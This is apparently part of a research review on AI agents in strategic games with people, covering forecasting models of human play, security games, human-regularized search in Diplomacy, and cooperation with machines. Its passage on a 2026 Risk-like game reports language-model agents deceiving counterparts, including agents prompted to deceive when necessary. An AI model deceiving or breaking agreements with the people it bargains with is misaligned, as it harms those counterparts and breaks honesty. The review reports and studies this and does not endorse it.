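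*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) addresses this with programs that renegotiate. Each program makes its usual demand, and if the demands clash, both propose less damaging outcomes and accept one that they both proposed. Under certain assumptions about what the parties believe, each prefers to take part, and none does worse than if it had given in completely to the other's demands. One of those assumptions is that refusing to take part won't lead an agent to bargain harder against those who do. The results also require each side to verify how the other's program would have responded to different commitments, which is difficult when an agent runs on a language model. Agents are also unlikely to work out such schemes unaided for now. In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk reported that current models were mostly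 poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with substantial background material.

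## Predicting what people will do

An agent that bargains with a person has to predict what that person will accept. One argument for human-like agents is that they predict this better, because they can base their predictions on what they would do in the person's place. But predicting people involves several tasks, and an agent that does well at one may do badly at another.

Suppose 60% of people put all their money into a common pot, 40% put in nothing, and nobody can tell the two groups apart in advance. A program that plays like the typical person contributes everything. It correctly predicts what any one partner will do 60% of the time, and no other guess does better, but a simulated population of such programs contains no free riders. A program that contributes everything with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise reproduces the 60/40 split, but it correctly predicts what one partner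 will do only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

Whether an agent needs to predict the typical reaction or the spread of reactions depends on the decision. In the earlier example, ultimatum responders accept $3 out of $10 in 73% of cases and $4 in 95%. An agent that knows only the typical reaction will offer $3, since most people accept it, and will earn $5.12 on average. An agent that knows the spread of reactions will offer $4 and earn $5.72 on average.

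### Formal models of human play

Quantal response equilibrium attributes departures from Nash equilibrium to errors, and level-k models to limited reasoning. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player best responds to level 1, and so on. In the beauty contest, players guess a number from 0 to 100, and the target is two thirds of the average guess. Random guesses average 50, so a level-1 player guesses about 33 and a level-2 player about 22.

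In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) compared these models on 13,863 choices that people made in 142 two-player games. They set each model's parameters on nine tenths of the games and tested it on the rest, so that a flexible model couldn't score best just by fitting quirks of the training data.

The researchers score a model by its likelihood, the probability it gave to all the choices people actually made, divided by the likelihood under random guessing. If a person picks one of three actions and the model gave that action 40%, that choice multiplies the score by 0.40 / 0.33 = 1.2. Over the roughly 1,400 choices in each test set, a factor of 1.2 per choice multiplies to about 10¹¹⁰.

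Quantal level-k, the best model from the earlier literature, reached about 10¹⁰⁹. In this model, people reason a limited number of steps and make errors, more often when an error lowers their payoff only slightly. A model with limited steps and no errors reached about 10⁹⁰, or 1.16 per choice. Quantal response equilibrium did even worse on the pooled data, though it did better on several of the separate datasets. The researchers then simplified quantal level-k from five parameters to two and got a slightly better score, 10¹¹⁰.

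Nash equilibrium can't be scored in its pure form because, in 82% of the games, every equilibrium gave zero probability to something that at least one person did. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore mixed in random play and fitted the amount to the data. Well over half of the resulting prediction was random play, and it still did worse on the pooled data than all five behavioral models. It predicted worse than quantal level-k even when the researchers chose the best-fitting equilibrium after the fact.

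A formula with two parameters predicts one-shot play much better than equilibrium does, and a designer can put it inside an agent with any aims. But the gain for each single choice is modest, at 1.2 times better than chance. Quantal level-k also classifies about a third of people as level 0, so it doesn't predict what those people will do.

*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides better support for the idea that human-like play helps prediction. The researchers asked 238 people to judge who would win in 121 board games, nearly all new to them, before playing. A program then made the same judgments by playing a few games against itself. When the program played like a novice, looking one move ahead and choosing with some randomness, it accounted for 81% of the variation in people's judgments, about as much as the noise in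 the data allowed. It accounted for 65% when it played like an expert, and 60% when it used a deep search of possible moves. An agent can therefore benefit from simulating a human-like player to predict what people will do, while still playing like an expert itself.

### Language models as forecasters

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known warning about using language models to predict people. The study asked models which of two gambles a participant would pick in 9,831 choice problems, each answered by at least 15 people. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its forecasts correlated at 0.94 with the rule "take the gamble with the higher expected value," while people's actual choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. GPT-4o's forecasts correlated with people's choices at 0.61.

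Reasoning raised GPT-4o's correlation with people from 0.48 to 0.61. It raised GPT-4-Turbo's only slightly, from 0.60 to 0.64, and also increased that model's average squared error because its forecasts became more extreme.

All the models in the gambling experiment are now old. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on personality surveys and on records of people playing economic games. General-purpose models predicted the population average more accurately than models trained specially on behavioral data, but they understated how much people differ. The specially trained models captured more of that variation but were often worse at forecasting individuals. *BehaviorBench* didn't repeat the gambling experiment, so it doesn't settle whether newer models still overrate people's rationality.

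The researchers also found that training models on more diverse behavioral data could improve both kinds of forecast. The conflict between the two is therefore partly due to training, although some of it will remain wherever people can't be told apart in advance.

### Reproducing the spread

The 11–20 money request game shows what this lack of variety looks like. Each of two players asks for between 11 and 20 shekels and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. The obvious request is 20, one step of reasoning leads to 19, two steps lead to 18, and so on. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, compare the equilibrium with the choices of 108 students in the original experiment:

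| Request | Students | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6% | 5% |
| 19 | 12% | 10% |
| 18 | 30% | 15% |
| 17 | 32% | 20% |
| 16 | 6% | 25% |
| 15 | 1% | 25% |
| 11 to 14 | 13% | 0% |

Manning and Horton had GPT-4o play the game 1,000 times without special instructions, and it asked for 19 in 87% of the runs. A person might give any one of these answers, but the distribution of all 1,000 is very different from what 1,000 people would produce.

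The researchers then wrote ten prompts, most describing a different depth of reasoning, and searched for the mixture of prompts that best matched the students' choices. About 47% of the weight went to a prompt for someone who varies between one and three steps of reasoning, 34% to one for someone who varies between zero and five, and 11% to one for someone who picks low numbers at random. The mixture cut the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of misfit that is zero when two distributions match, from 2.7 to 0.3.

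A good fit to one game is weak evidence that a set of prompts will predict play in other games. Manning and Horton tested ten prompts of the form "always pick 17", which can match the students perfectly. On two variants of the game with different payoffs, those prompts did worse than plain GPT-4o, while the reasoning prompts cut the misfit by 84% and 71%. A search over historical figures put 89% of the weight on Julius Caesar and barely improved the fit even in the original game.

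The largest test used 1,500 games drawn at random from a family of 883,320 variants, most of which had surely never appeared in any training data. Some rewarded players for matching each other, others for undercutting. About three people played each game. This is how much more probability the prompted mixture gave to people's actual choices than each alternative did:

| Compared with | Ratio per choice |
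|---|---|
| GPT-4o without special prompts | 1.54 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, a relative of level-k | 1.48 |
| Nash equilibrium with 20% random play | 1.38 |
| Random guessing | 1.22 |

The mixture beat random guessing (last row) by less than it beat anything else, so random guessing must have predicted people better, on average, than plain GPT-4o, equilibrium or the cognitive hierarchy model. The cognitive hierarchy model may also have been a weak baseline, because Manning and Horton set its average depth of reasoning at 1.5 steps, a standard value, whereas Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated about 0.7 from their data. An average of 1.5 implies that 22% of people choose at random, compared with about half at 0.7.

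Two studies from November 2026 tried other ways to recover the spread of human behavior. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had one language model read records of earlier experiments and score each participant from 0 to 10 on traits drawn from the research literature. Another model then played new games with one of these profiles in its prompt. In public goods games, three-way bargaining and money request games, the model matched human outcomes better with a profile containing only the most useful trait than with no profile or a general-purpose character description. Adding more traits had no clear benefit.

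These profiles worked less reliably in types of game other than the one they were learned in, where they sometimes made predictions worse than using no profile at all. A principal's data on how people share costs may therefore not help an agent haggle.

*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compares ten decision models with eight language models. Decision models are a new type of AI model that reads a situation and a list of options and returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. In five classic economic games, the four leading decision models came closer to the spread of human answers than the language models did in 79 of 80 comparisons. The language models were better at giving the most common human answer.

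That split arises because the two measures reward different things. To test for the most common answer, the researchers draw one answer from the model and one from a person and check which is more typical of people. In the 11–20 game, a program that always asks for 17 would win this comparison 68% of the time. A second person drawn at random would win only 38% of the time, because people often give unusual answers. A program can therefore look "more human than humans" on this test while failing to match the answers of two thirds of people.

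The study's job-choice experiment used choices that real applicants had made between a standard job and a more flexible one at various wages. As the wage gap changed, the leading decision models shifted gradually from one job to the other, as people did, but the language models switched abruptly. An employer's agent that relied on such a language model would predict that everyone would accept one wage and nobody would accept a slightly lower one.

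In repeated games too, a model can match people's average behavior without matching how individuals behave. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) placed copies of a model on a grid of 625 players, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its neighbors. They tried nine models and continued with Llama 4 because its average cooperation was closest to that of people, so the match is partly a result of the selection. Cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people. But individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, compared with 17 for people, and the copies responded to their neighbors' cooperation differently than people did. On a second, less regular network, the standard deviation was close to the human figure, at 15 points compared with 16.

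### Forecasting one counterpart

None of the evidence on spread shows that a model can forecast what a particular person will do. Na and colleagues say their results concern populations, because different people took part in the learning and test experiments. They also cite Binz and colleagues (2026), who found that adding people's demographic and questionnaire answers to a prompt did little to improve forecasts of their individual responses.

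A person's earlier moves in the game should help more. In one BehaviorBench task, a model forecasts someone's next move from their earlier rounds, and in another it forecasts their first move in one game from their play in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 stood out on the benchmark's individual-level tasks as a whole, which also include surveys and personality scores.

An agent also has to revise its forecast as the game goes on. Teo attributes the Qwen models' flat contributions in public goods games to their failure to update their beliefs about the other players as play reveals what they are like. By contrast, the newer models that Wang and colleagues tested at rock-paper-scissors spotted their opponents' habits sooner than people did. Those opponents were simple bots, but the result shows that a player can forecast an opponent well while playing quite unlike a person.

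Records of people playing people can also mislead an agent about how people will play against it. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) paid people to play the beauty contest against both humans and language models. The participants guessed significantly lower against the models, and more of them guessed zero. An agent trained only on games between people would have guessed too high against these participants.

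### Do models project their own reasoning onto people?

An agent can predict people well without playing as they do, as Kraus's SIGAL showed. In the beauty contest, it even has to play differently to win, because the winning guess is below other people's average guess.

Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, had five models play a beauty contest against 17 opponents, described to them as undergraduates. In the original experiment, students guessed 36.7 on average, so the best guess against them is about 24. Each model's guess also implies a forecast, namely the average that would make that guess the best one:

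| Model | Average guess | Implied forecast of the others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 4 |

All five models guessed much lower than the students. The two OpenAI models guessed close to the best response, so a low guess does not necessarily show a failure to understand people. Llama 4 Maverick, however, guessed as if undergraduates were almost perfect game theorists.

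Llama's guess looks like projection, in which a model assumes that others reason as it does. But the prompt encouraged this by telling each model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. The models also changed their guesses when the prompt described different opponents, which they would not have done if they were only projecting. Llama guessed 23 on average against people who score badly on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers, and 0.5 against people who score well. Gemini guessed 25 and 0.4 against the same two groups.

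Liu and colleagues come closest to a direct test, which would compare a model's own choices with its forecasts of people in the same situations. GPT-4o's choices between gambles had a correlation of 0.90 with expected value, and its forecasts of people's choices had nearly the same correlation. The similarity could mean that GPT-4o projects its own way of choosing onto people, but the researchers raise another possible explanation. Models learn from books and articles whose mistakes editors have removed, so the text may show people as more logical than they are. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to forecast monkeys' choices instead, its predictions became less rational and closer to what people actually choose. So GPT-4o could predict less rational choices, but by default it treated people as more rational than they are.

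Making the model's judgments more human-like may not correct this, because people make a similar mistake. In a second experiment, people and models saw someone's choice and inferred what that person wanted. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's, and both were consistent with the assumption that others choose rationally.

If models do project, better reasoning could make their forecasts worse in hard games. Ferraz and colleagues found that the correlation between a game's complexity and playing the prescribed action was −0.44 for people but only −0.18 for the reasoning model GPT-OSS, so the model's own choices become a poorer guide to people's as complexity rises. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found a related gap when they gave language models experiments designed to reveal human biases. More advanced models answered preference questions more like people do, but they often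 answered belief questions rationally where people are biased.

Forecasts of what people will do improve when they include shallow reasoning, errors and differences between people. An agent can make such forecasts without sharing those traits, so the claim that human-like agents predict people better is only partly right. The risk is in letting a strong reasoner improvise its forecast in the middle of a negotiation. A designer can instead have the agent state a forecast before it chooses, as Akata and colleagues did to get GPT-4 to coordinate better, and then check its forecasts against what people did.

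## Agents that seek payoff while staying close to human play

An agent that can forecast people's actions can ignore the forecast and play the equilibrium, choose the best response to the forecast, or look for a high payoff among the actions a person might take in its position. Researchers have tried all three approaches with people in security, cooperative games and the board game Diplomacy.

### Patrols against fallible attackers

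An airport with eight terminals and three patrols cannot guard everything, and an attacker who watched it for weeks could learn any fixed schedule and strike where there was no patrol. *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, describes a program that randomizes police schedules at Los Angeles International Airport. The police began using it for road checkpoints in August 2007 and for dog patrols that November.

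ARMOR treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it before choosing. The follower knows the probabilities but not where the patrols will be on a given day. In a leader-follower equilibrium, the follower plays a best response to the leader's strategy, and the leader commits to the strategy that earns the most given that response. The researchers illustrate the value of commitment with this game, where the leader's payoff comes first:

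| | Follower plays C | Follower plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both players choose at once, A is dominant for the leader, so the follower plays C and the leader earns 2. If the leader commits to B, the follower prefers D and the leader earns 3. If the leader commits to a coin flip between A and B, the follower still prefers D, and the leader averages 3.5. The best commitment is to play A two thirds of the time, which earns an average of 3.67.

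At that point, however, the follower is indifferent between C and D, and the calculation assumes the follower will pick the one that is better for the leader. A follower who instead makes errors as in quantal response, with a precision of 3, picks C half the time, and the leader's average drops to 2.67. A leader who plans for this follower plays A only 36% of the time. D is then clearly better for the follower, who picks it 94% of the time, and the leader averages 3.24.

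The early airport software assumed a perfect attacker. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, tested that assumption with an online game in which people chose one of eight doors, three of them guarded. In one version, players saw the exact probability of a guard at each door. The schedule designed for a perfect attacker should have earned the defender 0.39 points on average, but it earned −2.19 because only 12.5% of players chose a door that good for the defender. A schedule from COBRA, a method that allows for small mistakes and for a tendency to think all doors are equally guarded, earned −0.33. With another set of rewards, the perfect-attacker schedule did significantly better than every alternative in the original test. COBRA scored slightly higher there only after the researchers changed its settings and recruited new players.

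Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, computed schedules against a quantal-response attacker. These earned significantly more than schedules computed against a perfect attacker in six of seven payoff sets, with no significant difference in the seventh. The quantal-response schedules also beat COBRA in five of the seven. COBRA sometimes left a target almost unguarded because attacking it looked like a bad choice, but about 10% of players attacked one such target anyway.

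The quantal-response model's advantage was in predicting how attacks were spread across targets. Its predicted spread was at a distance of 0.23 from the real one, compared with 0.76 for the perfect-attacker model. A defender who has to divide guards among several targets needs this spread. The two models were equally accurate at predicting a player's most likely target, and both were wrong for 67% of players.

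A poor model of people can still be worse than none. The MATCH method limits the defender's losses when an attacker departs from the best response, without estimating how often attackers do so. In earlier tests it beat quantal-response schedules, even after researchers had refitted the quantal-response model to more data. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) responded with a better model in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*. They kept quantal response's random errors but assumed that attackers judge a target by a weighted sum of its reward, its penalty and the chance of a guard, instead of by its expected value. The new model's predictions fitted people's choices in 51% of 100 test games, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response.

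They then compared schedules in 22 games for each group of players. The table counts only statistically significant differences:

| Players and game | Compared with | New model better | New model worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | MATCH | 13 | 1 |
| Security experts, 8 targets | Perfect-attacker schedule | 19 | 0 |
| Security experts, 8 targets | MATCH | 6 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets | MATCH | 8 | 3 |
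| Online workers, 24 targets, model refitted | MATCH | 11 | 1 |

The experts were current or former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit. They came somewhat closer to perfect play than the online workers, with an estimated precision of 0.91 compared with 0.77, but planning for a perfect attacker was still a mistake. The model's advantage over MATCH was smaller with new players and a larger game, though in the larger game it grew again when the researchers refitted the model. A defender with little data on its attackers therefore has less reason to choose a model of people over a cautious method that doesn't use one.

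None of the participants in these experiments were real attackers. Kraus reports that TRUSTS is the only one of the deployed security systems to have had a true field test. On the Los Angeles metro, its schedules for catching fare evaders did significantly better than random schedules that officers adjusted using what they saw on the day. This result supports using game theory for patrols, but the test didn't compare schedules that assume perfect attackers with schedules that assume fallible ones. PROTECT, which schedules patrols for the US Coast Guard, does use quantal response.

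Kraus suggests that equilibrium works better in security than in negotiation because an attacker makes one choice and a negotiator makes many. Her group's equilibrium agent did well in only one negotiation game, in which two suppliers competed for a customer. As the customer, the agent outscored people in the United States, Israel and China, perhaps because competition made the suppliers accept poor offers. As a supplier, it did worse than people, mainly because human customers sometimes failed to reach their goal even when they had everything they needed. The group then built a more cautious agent that accounted for the chance of this failure, estimated separately for each country. It outscored human suppliers in all three.

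### Partners trained on copies of themselves

In security games, a defender with a wrong model of people loses points. When an agent and a person share a goal, a wrong model can stop them from working together at all. In the cooperative video game Overcooked, two cooks in a cramped kitchen prepare and serve as many dishes as they can. Many agents learn such games by self-play, practicing against or alongside copies of themselves.

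Two cooks work in a simplified kitchen shaped like a ring. If they walk around it in the same direction, they serve 10 dishes. If they walk in opposite directions, they block each other and serve none. An agent trained with its own copy may settle on either direction, and both give it a perfect score. But if people walk clockwise 80% of the time, the clockwise agent averages 8 dishes with a person and the counterclockwise agent averages 2. This difference doesn't show up in the training scores, and more training won't remove it, because both directions are equilibria.

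Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, compared two kinds of agent in Overcooked. They trained one by self-play and the other alongside a model that imitated recorded human play. In simulations with a human-like partner, the self-play agents did much worse than the agents trained with the human model. They also did worse with real people, but by a smaller margin.

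An agent can also become a good partner without human data. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained several self-play agents from different random starting points and saved copies of each at different stages of training. They then trained a final agent to work well with all of them. Because these partners varied in habits and skill, the final agent couldn't rely on conventions that only one partner shared. When paired with people in Overcooked, it scored higher than a self-play agent and an agent trained with a model of people, and people preferred it as a partner.

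This method depends on the practice partners' behavior happening to cover what people do. That is plausible in a small kitchen, but much less so in a game with thousands of possible conventions. It is also much less plausible in conversation, because agents that invent their own signals through self-play have almost no chance of inventing English.

### A penalty for leaving human play

Copying people avoids private conventions but tends to produce weak players. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, point out that in chess and Go, programs trained only to imitate strong players play worse than the people they imitate. They let the agent search for better actions but penalize it for departing from human play.

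Let τ(a) be the probability that people choose action a, learned from records of their games, and let Q(a) be the action's expected value to the agent. The agent chooses its own probabilities π(a) to maximize

Σ π(a)·Q(a) − w · Σ π(a)·ln(π(a)/τ(a))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the agent's play is from people's. The weight w sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference.

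At the maximum, the agent can't gain by shifting a little probability from one action to another, so an extra bit of probability must be worth the same everywhere. That means Q(a) − w·ln(π(a)/τ(a)) has the same value for every action. Solving for π(a), and scaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

π(a) = τ(a)·e^(Q(a)/w) / Σ τ(b)·e^(Q(b)/w)

The agent starts from the human probabilities and raises those of the more valuable actions. If people chose every action equally often, this would be the logit formula for quantal response with a precision of 1/w.

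For example, an agent has made an agreement that earns it 4 if it keeps its word and 5 if it doesn't. People in this position keep their word 90% of the time.

| Weight on staying close to people | Agent breaks the agreement |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 12% |

Raising the weight on staying close to human play shifts the agent from nearly maximizing payoff to nearly imitating people. Whatever the weight, the agent chooses between two actions of equal value in the same proportions as people do. It never takes an action that people never take, however good that action is.

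The penalty can also determine which convention self-play reaches. If both copies of the agent in the ring kitchen are penalized for departing from people's 80% preference for clockwise, walking counterclockwise is still stable at a penalty weight of 1, since each copy expects the other to do it. At a weight of 3, it is no longer stable, and the copies walk clockwise 99% of the time. The human data only has to determine which convention the agents adopt, and they then follow it more consistently than people do.

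In chess and Go, adding a search that stays close to human play improved both strength and prediction of human moves. The best available model imitating chess players rated around 1900 predicted 53.2% of their moves. Jacob and colleagues raised this to 54.3% by adding such a search to the model. With some settings, the combination won more than 90% of games against the model alone and still predicted human moves better. But when they let the search stray too far from human play, it predicted human moves less accurately than the model alone.

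*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) extended the approach to training for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. It used a range of penalty weights to model players of different skill, then trained a partner for them. The penalty always measured departure from the original model of human play, because a model updated along with the agent could have drifted away from human conventions.

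### Diplomacy

The hardest test of this method was Diplomacy, a game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. They need support from each other's units to make much progress, but only one player can win outright. In the "no-press" version, players can't exchange messages, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

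An agent called DORA learned Diplomacy from scratch by self-play. It was superhuman in a two-player version, where the minimax theorem applies. The theorem no longer applies with seven players, and success depends on understanding how the others play and fitting in with them.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a 200-game tournament in which 62 people played against DORA and three other agents. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. The seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so the average score is about 14%.

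| Agent | How it learned | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a penalty for leaving human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a lower penalty for some players | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to an imitation of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% | 32 |

DORA was therefore about average among people, far below superhuman. The gap between it and the best Diplodocus agent is nearly three standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. The smaller gaps are less certain. Bakhtin and colleagues say that the tournament alone doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. Diplodocus did beat BRBot by about 10 percentage points in a separate test among programs.

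When Diplodocus plans a turn, it assumes that the other players put anywhere from a low to a fairly high weight on staying close to human play, while it uses nearly the lowest weight for itself. On the first turn it uses a higher weight for itself, so that its openings look more human. In the ring kitchen, this approach would mean expecting others to follow the human convention and then doing whatever serves the most dishes. Diplodocus is thus close to a payoff maximizer that uses human play mainly to predict what the other players will do.

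BRBot also has a model of people, but it responds only to that model, including predicted mistakes that real players would be less likely to make. Another agent, DNVI, started from human play but trained without a penalty for departing from it, so it drifted away. It scored 15% against other programs, compared with 28 to 29% for the two Diplodocus agents.

Later in 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, an agent that could also converse with other players, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning*. Cicero planned its moves with a method that penalized departures from human play, and used a language model to write messages that fitted the plan. Over 40 games in an online league with 82 people, it scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. No self-play agent took part, so the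 result doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

### Language-model agents in 2026

Diplodocus and Cicero needed large records of human games and special training. Today's language models can join such a game with only the rules in the prompt. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests these models in a new four-player war game based on Risk. Each player has a secret objective, and the first to achieve theirs wins. Players can bargain in private, promise not to attack and send troops to help each other, but no rule makes them keep their promises. The researchers chose a simpler game than Diplomacy because Diplomacy rewards planning more than skill in dealing with others.

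Forty people from one university played 82 games, each against three agents drawn from six Google, OpenAI and xAI models, and won 41.5% of them. When agents replaced the people in the same starting positions and played against other agents, the mixed group of models won 22% and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6%. The best model therefore did about as well as people without training on records of human games, though people faced a mixed group of models, while Gemini faced only other agents.

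Similar win rates hid different ways of bargaining. People promised to send troops in about 6% of their deals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro made such promises about half as often as it made deals. Gemini accepted 80% of its deals without a counteroffer, compared with 56% for people. It kept 78% of its agreements and people kept 65%. Gemini was not more honest in any simple sense, however, since it sent a deceptive message in 31% of its negotiations, judging by its own private reasoning. (The researchers had no such record for people.)

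The researchers then prompted the mixed group of models to bargain more as people had. Agents told to press for better terms and agents told to seek more support from others each won 30.9% of games, up from 22.2%. Because people had been less reliable than the models, the researchers also tried telling agents to deceive when necessary. Those agents deceived others in 83% of negotiations, kept fewer agreements and won 32.7% of games. All these gains came against other language models, and people might be harder to deceive or quicker to retaliate.

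These agents had no penalty for leaving human play, but their results show a limit of any method that takes people as its model. Human regularization solves the problem of private conventions and lets an agent improve on human mistakes without becoming unreadable, but it doesn't make the agent care about its partner. In the agreement example, the agent keeps its word only because people usually do, and it does so less as the weight on staying close to human play falls. Even an agent that perfectly imitated players like those in *Cooperate to Compete* would break about a third of its agreements.

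Concern for the partner has to be included in the value Q. Suppose the partner earns 4 if the agent keeps the agreement and 1 if it doesn't, and the agent counts half of the partner's payoff as its own. Keeping the agreement is then worth 6 to the agent, and breaking it 5.5. At the lowest weight in the table, 0.25, the agent breaks the agreement 1.5% of the time instead of 86%.

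## How people treat fair, selfish and generous machines

An agent that gives weight to its partner's payoff will keep agreements that an agent maximizing only its own payoff would break. Its principal gains from this only if people cooperate in return, but they may instead exploit a machine they expect to cooperate. Experiments in which people played against machines have found both reactions.

### The machine penalty

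People usually cooperate less when they know their partner is a machine, which researchers call the machine penalty. Outside the laboratory, too, human drivers are more likely to deny the right of way to a self-driving car than to another driver, according to reports cited in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024).

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reviews earlier work and finds that the penalty is clearest in one-shot games without communication. Distrust does not seem to explain it. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) found that people in such games expected an AI partner to cooperate as much as a human would, yet they cooperated with it less and felt less guilt about exploiting it.

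In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, this looks like a lower β toward machines, meaning that people mind being ahead of a machine less than being ahead of a person. The threshold for β in the earlier prisoner's dilemma was 0.4, so someone with a β of 0.6 toward people and 0.3 toward machines would cooperate with a person and defect against a machine, even if they were certain that both would cooperate. The machine can't change this by convincing people that it will cooperate, because they already believe it.

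This kind of exploitation doesn't occur in every culture, according to *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*. Most experiments use students from a single country, so their results may not hold elsewhere.

A machine can reduce the penalty by passing for human. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*. As the title suggests, people cooperate less when a machine discloses what it is. An agent that has to identify itself must earn cooperation in some other way.

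### Three dispositions compared

Wang, Song and colleagues compared dispositions directly in an experiment first published as *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (2024). They recruited 1,152 students in China, 144 for each of eight conditions. Each participant played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, every time with a new partner. Each player earned 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the cooperator 10. Before choosing, the partners sent each other two messages. In four conditions, participants knew whether their partners were people or "intelligent machines". In the other four, they knew only that a partner could be either.

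The machines all ran on GPT-4, and their prompts differed by only a few lines. The generous agent ("cooperative" in the study) was instructed to maximize both players' payoffs and to care about its partner's feelings. The selfish agent was instructed to maximize only its own payoff. The fair agent was instructed to maximize its own payoff but also to value fairness and its partner's payoff and feelings, though less than its own. None of the prompts specified which action to choose.

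In simulations without messages, the fair agent was a conditional cooperator. It cooperated 96% of the time with a program that always cooperated and 41% of the time with one that always defected. The same prompt had much less effect on the older GPT-3.5, which cooperated 31% of the time with the first program and 24% with the second.

These are the results when participants knew what their partner was. The ranges in the second column are cooperation rates inferred from the published figures on agreements and broken promises.

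| Partner | People cooperated | Gap to a human partner | People broke an agreement | Partner broke an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 43–54% | – | 45% | 45% |
| Fair agent | 39–50% | 3.8 points | 57% | 10% |
| Generous agent | 26–37% | 16.9 points | 68% | 0% |
| Selfish agent | 17–28% | 26.5 points | 79% | 72% |

Only the fair agent came close to a human partner. The 3.8-point gap between them was not statistically significant, although the data are compatible with a penalty of up to 13 points. People broke agreements with the fair agent more often than with each other, but the fair agent partly offset this by reaching an agreement in 87.5% of its meetings, compared with roughly 75 to 81% in the other conditions.

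The researchers tested the disclosed fair agent in Xi'an and the other three disclosed conditions in Kunming, so differences between the two groups of students may explain part of the result. When participants didn't know what their partner was, the order was the same but the gaps were smaller, at 2.2 points for the fair agent, 6.3 for the generous one and 12.5 for the selfish one. That comparison has a similar weakness, because the human pairs and the fair agent were tested in one city and the other two agents in another.

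### Why the generous agent did worse than the fair one

The payoffs gave people no reason to treat the fair agent better than the generous one, though they may have done so because it sometimes defected. Defecting gained a participant 10 points if the partner cooperated (80 instead of 70) and 30 if the partner defected (40 instead of 10). Breaking an agreement therefore gained 10 points with the generous agent and an average of 12 with the fair agent, which broke one agreement in ten. Participants never met the same partner again, so one who cared only about money had slightly more reason to defect against the fair agent.

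Wang and colleagues instead credit social norms. They argue that the fair agent behaved as people expect others to behave, generally cooperating but stopping when its partner seemed unlikely to cooperate. In their view, this led people to apply the norms they use with each other. After the games, participants guessed how often other participants in their condition had cooperated, and earned a bonus if they were right. The average guess was 54% with the fair agent, 39% with the generous agent, 37% with human partners and 22% with the selfish agent.

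Participants also rated their partners on a scale from −3 to 3. They rated the generous agent the most trustworthy (2.4, compared with 1.5 for the fair agent and −0.6 for other people) but the least intelligent (−0.1, compared with 0.5 for the fair agent and 0.6 for people). As in the work of Karpus and colleagues, people took advantage of a machine they trusted.

Participants gave these answers after playing ten rounds, so their behavior may have influenced their answers rather than the reverse.

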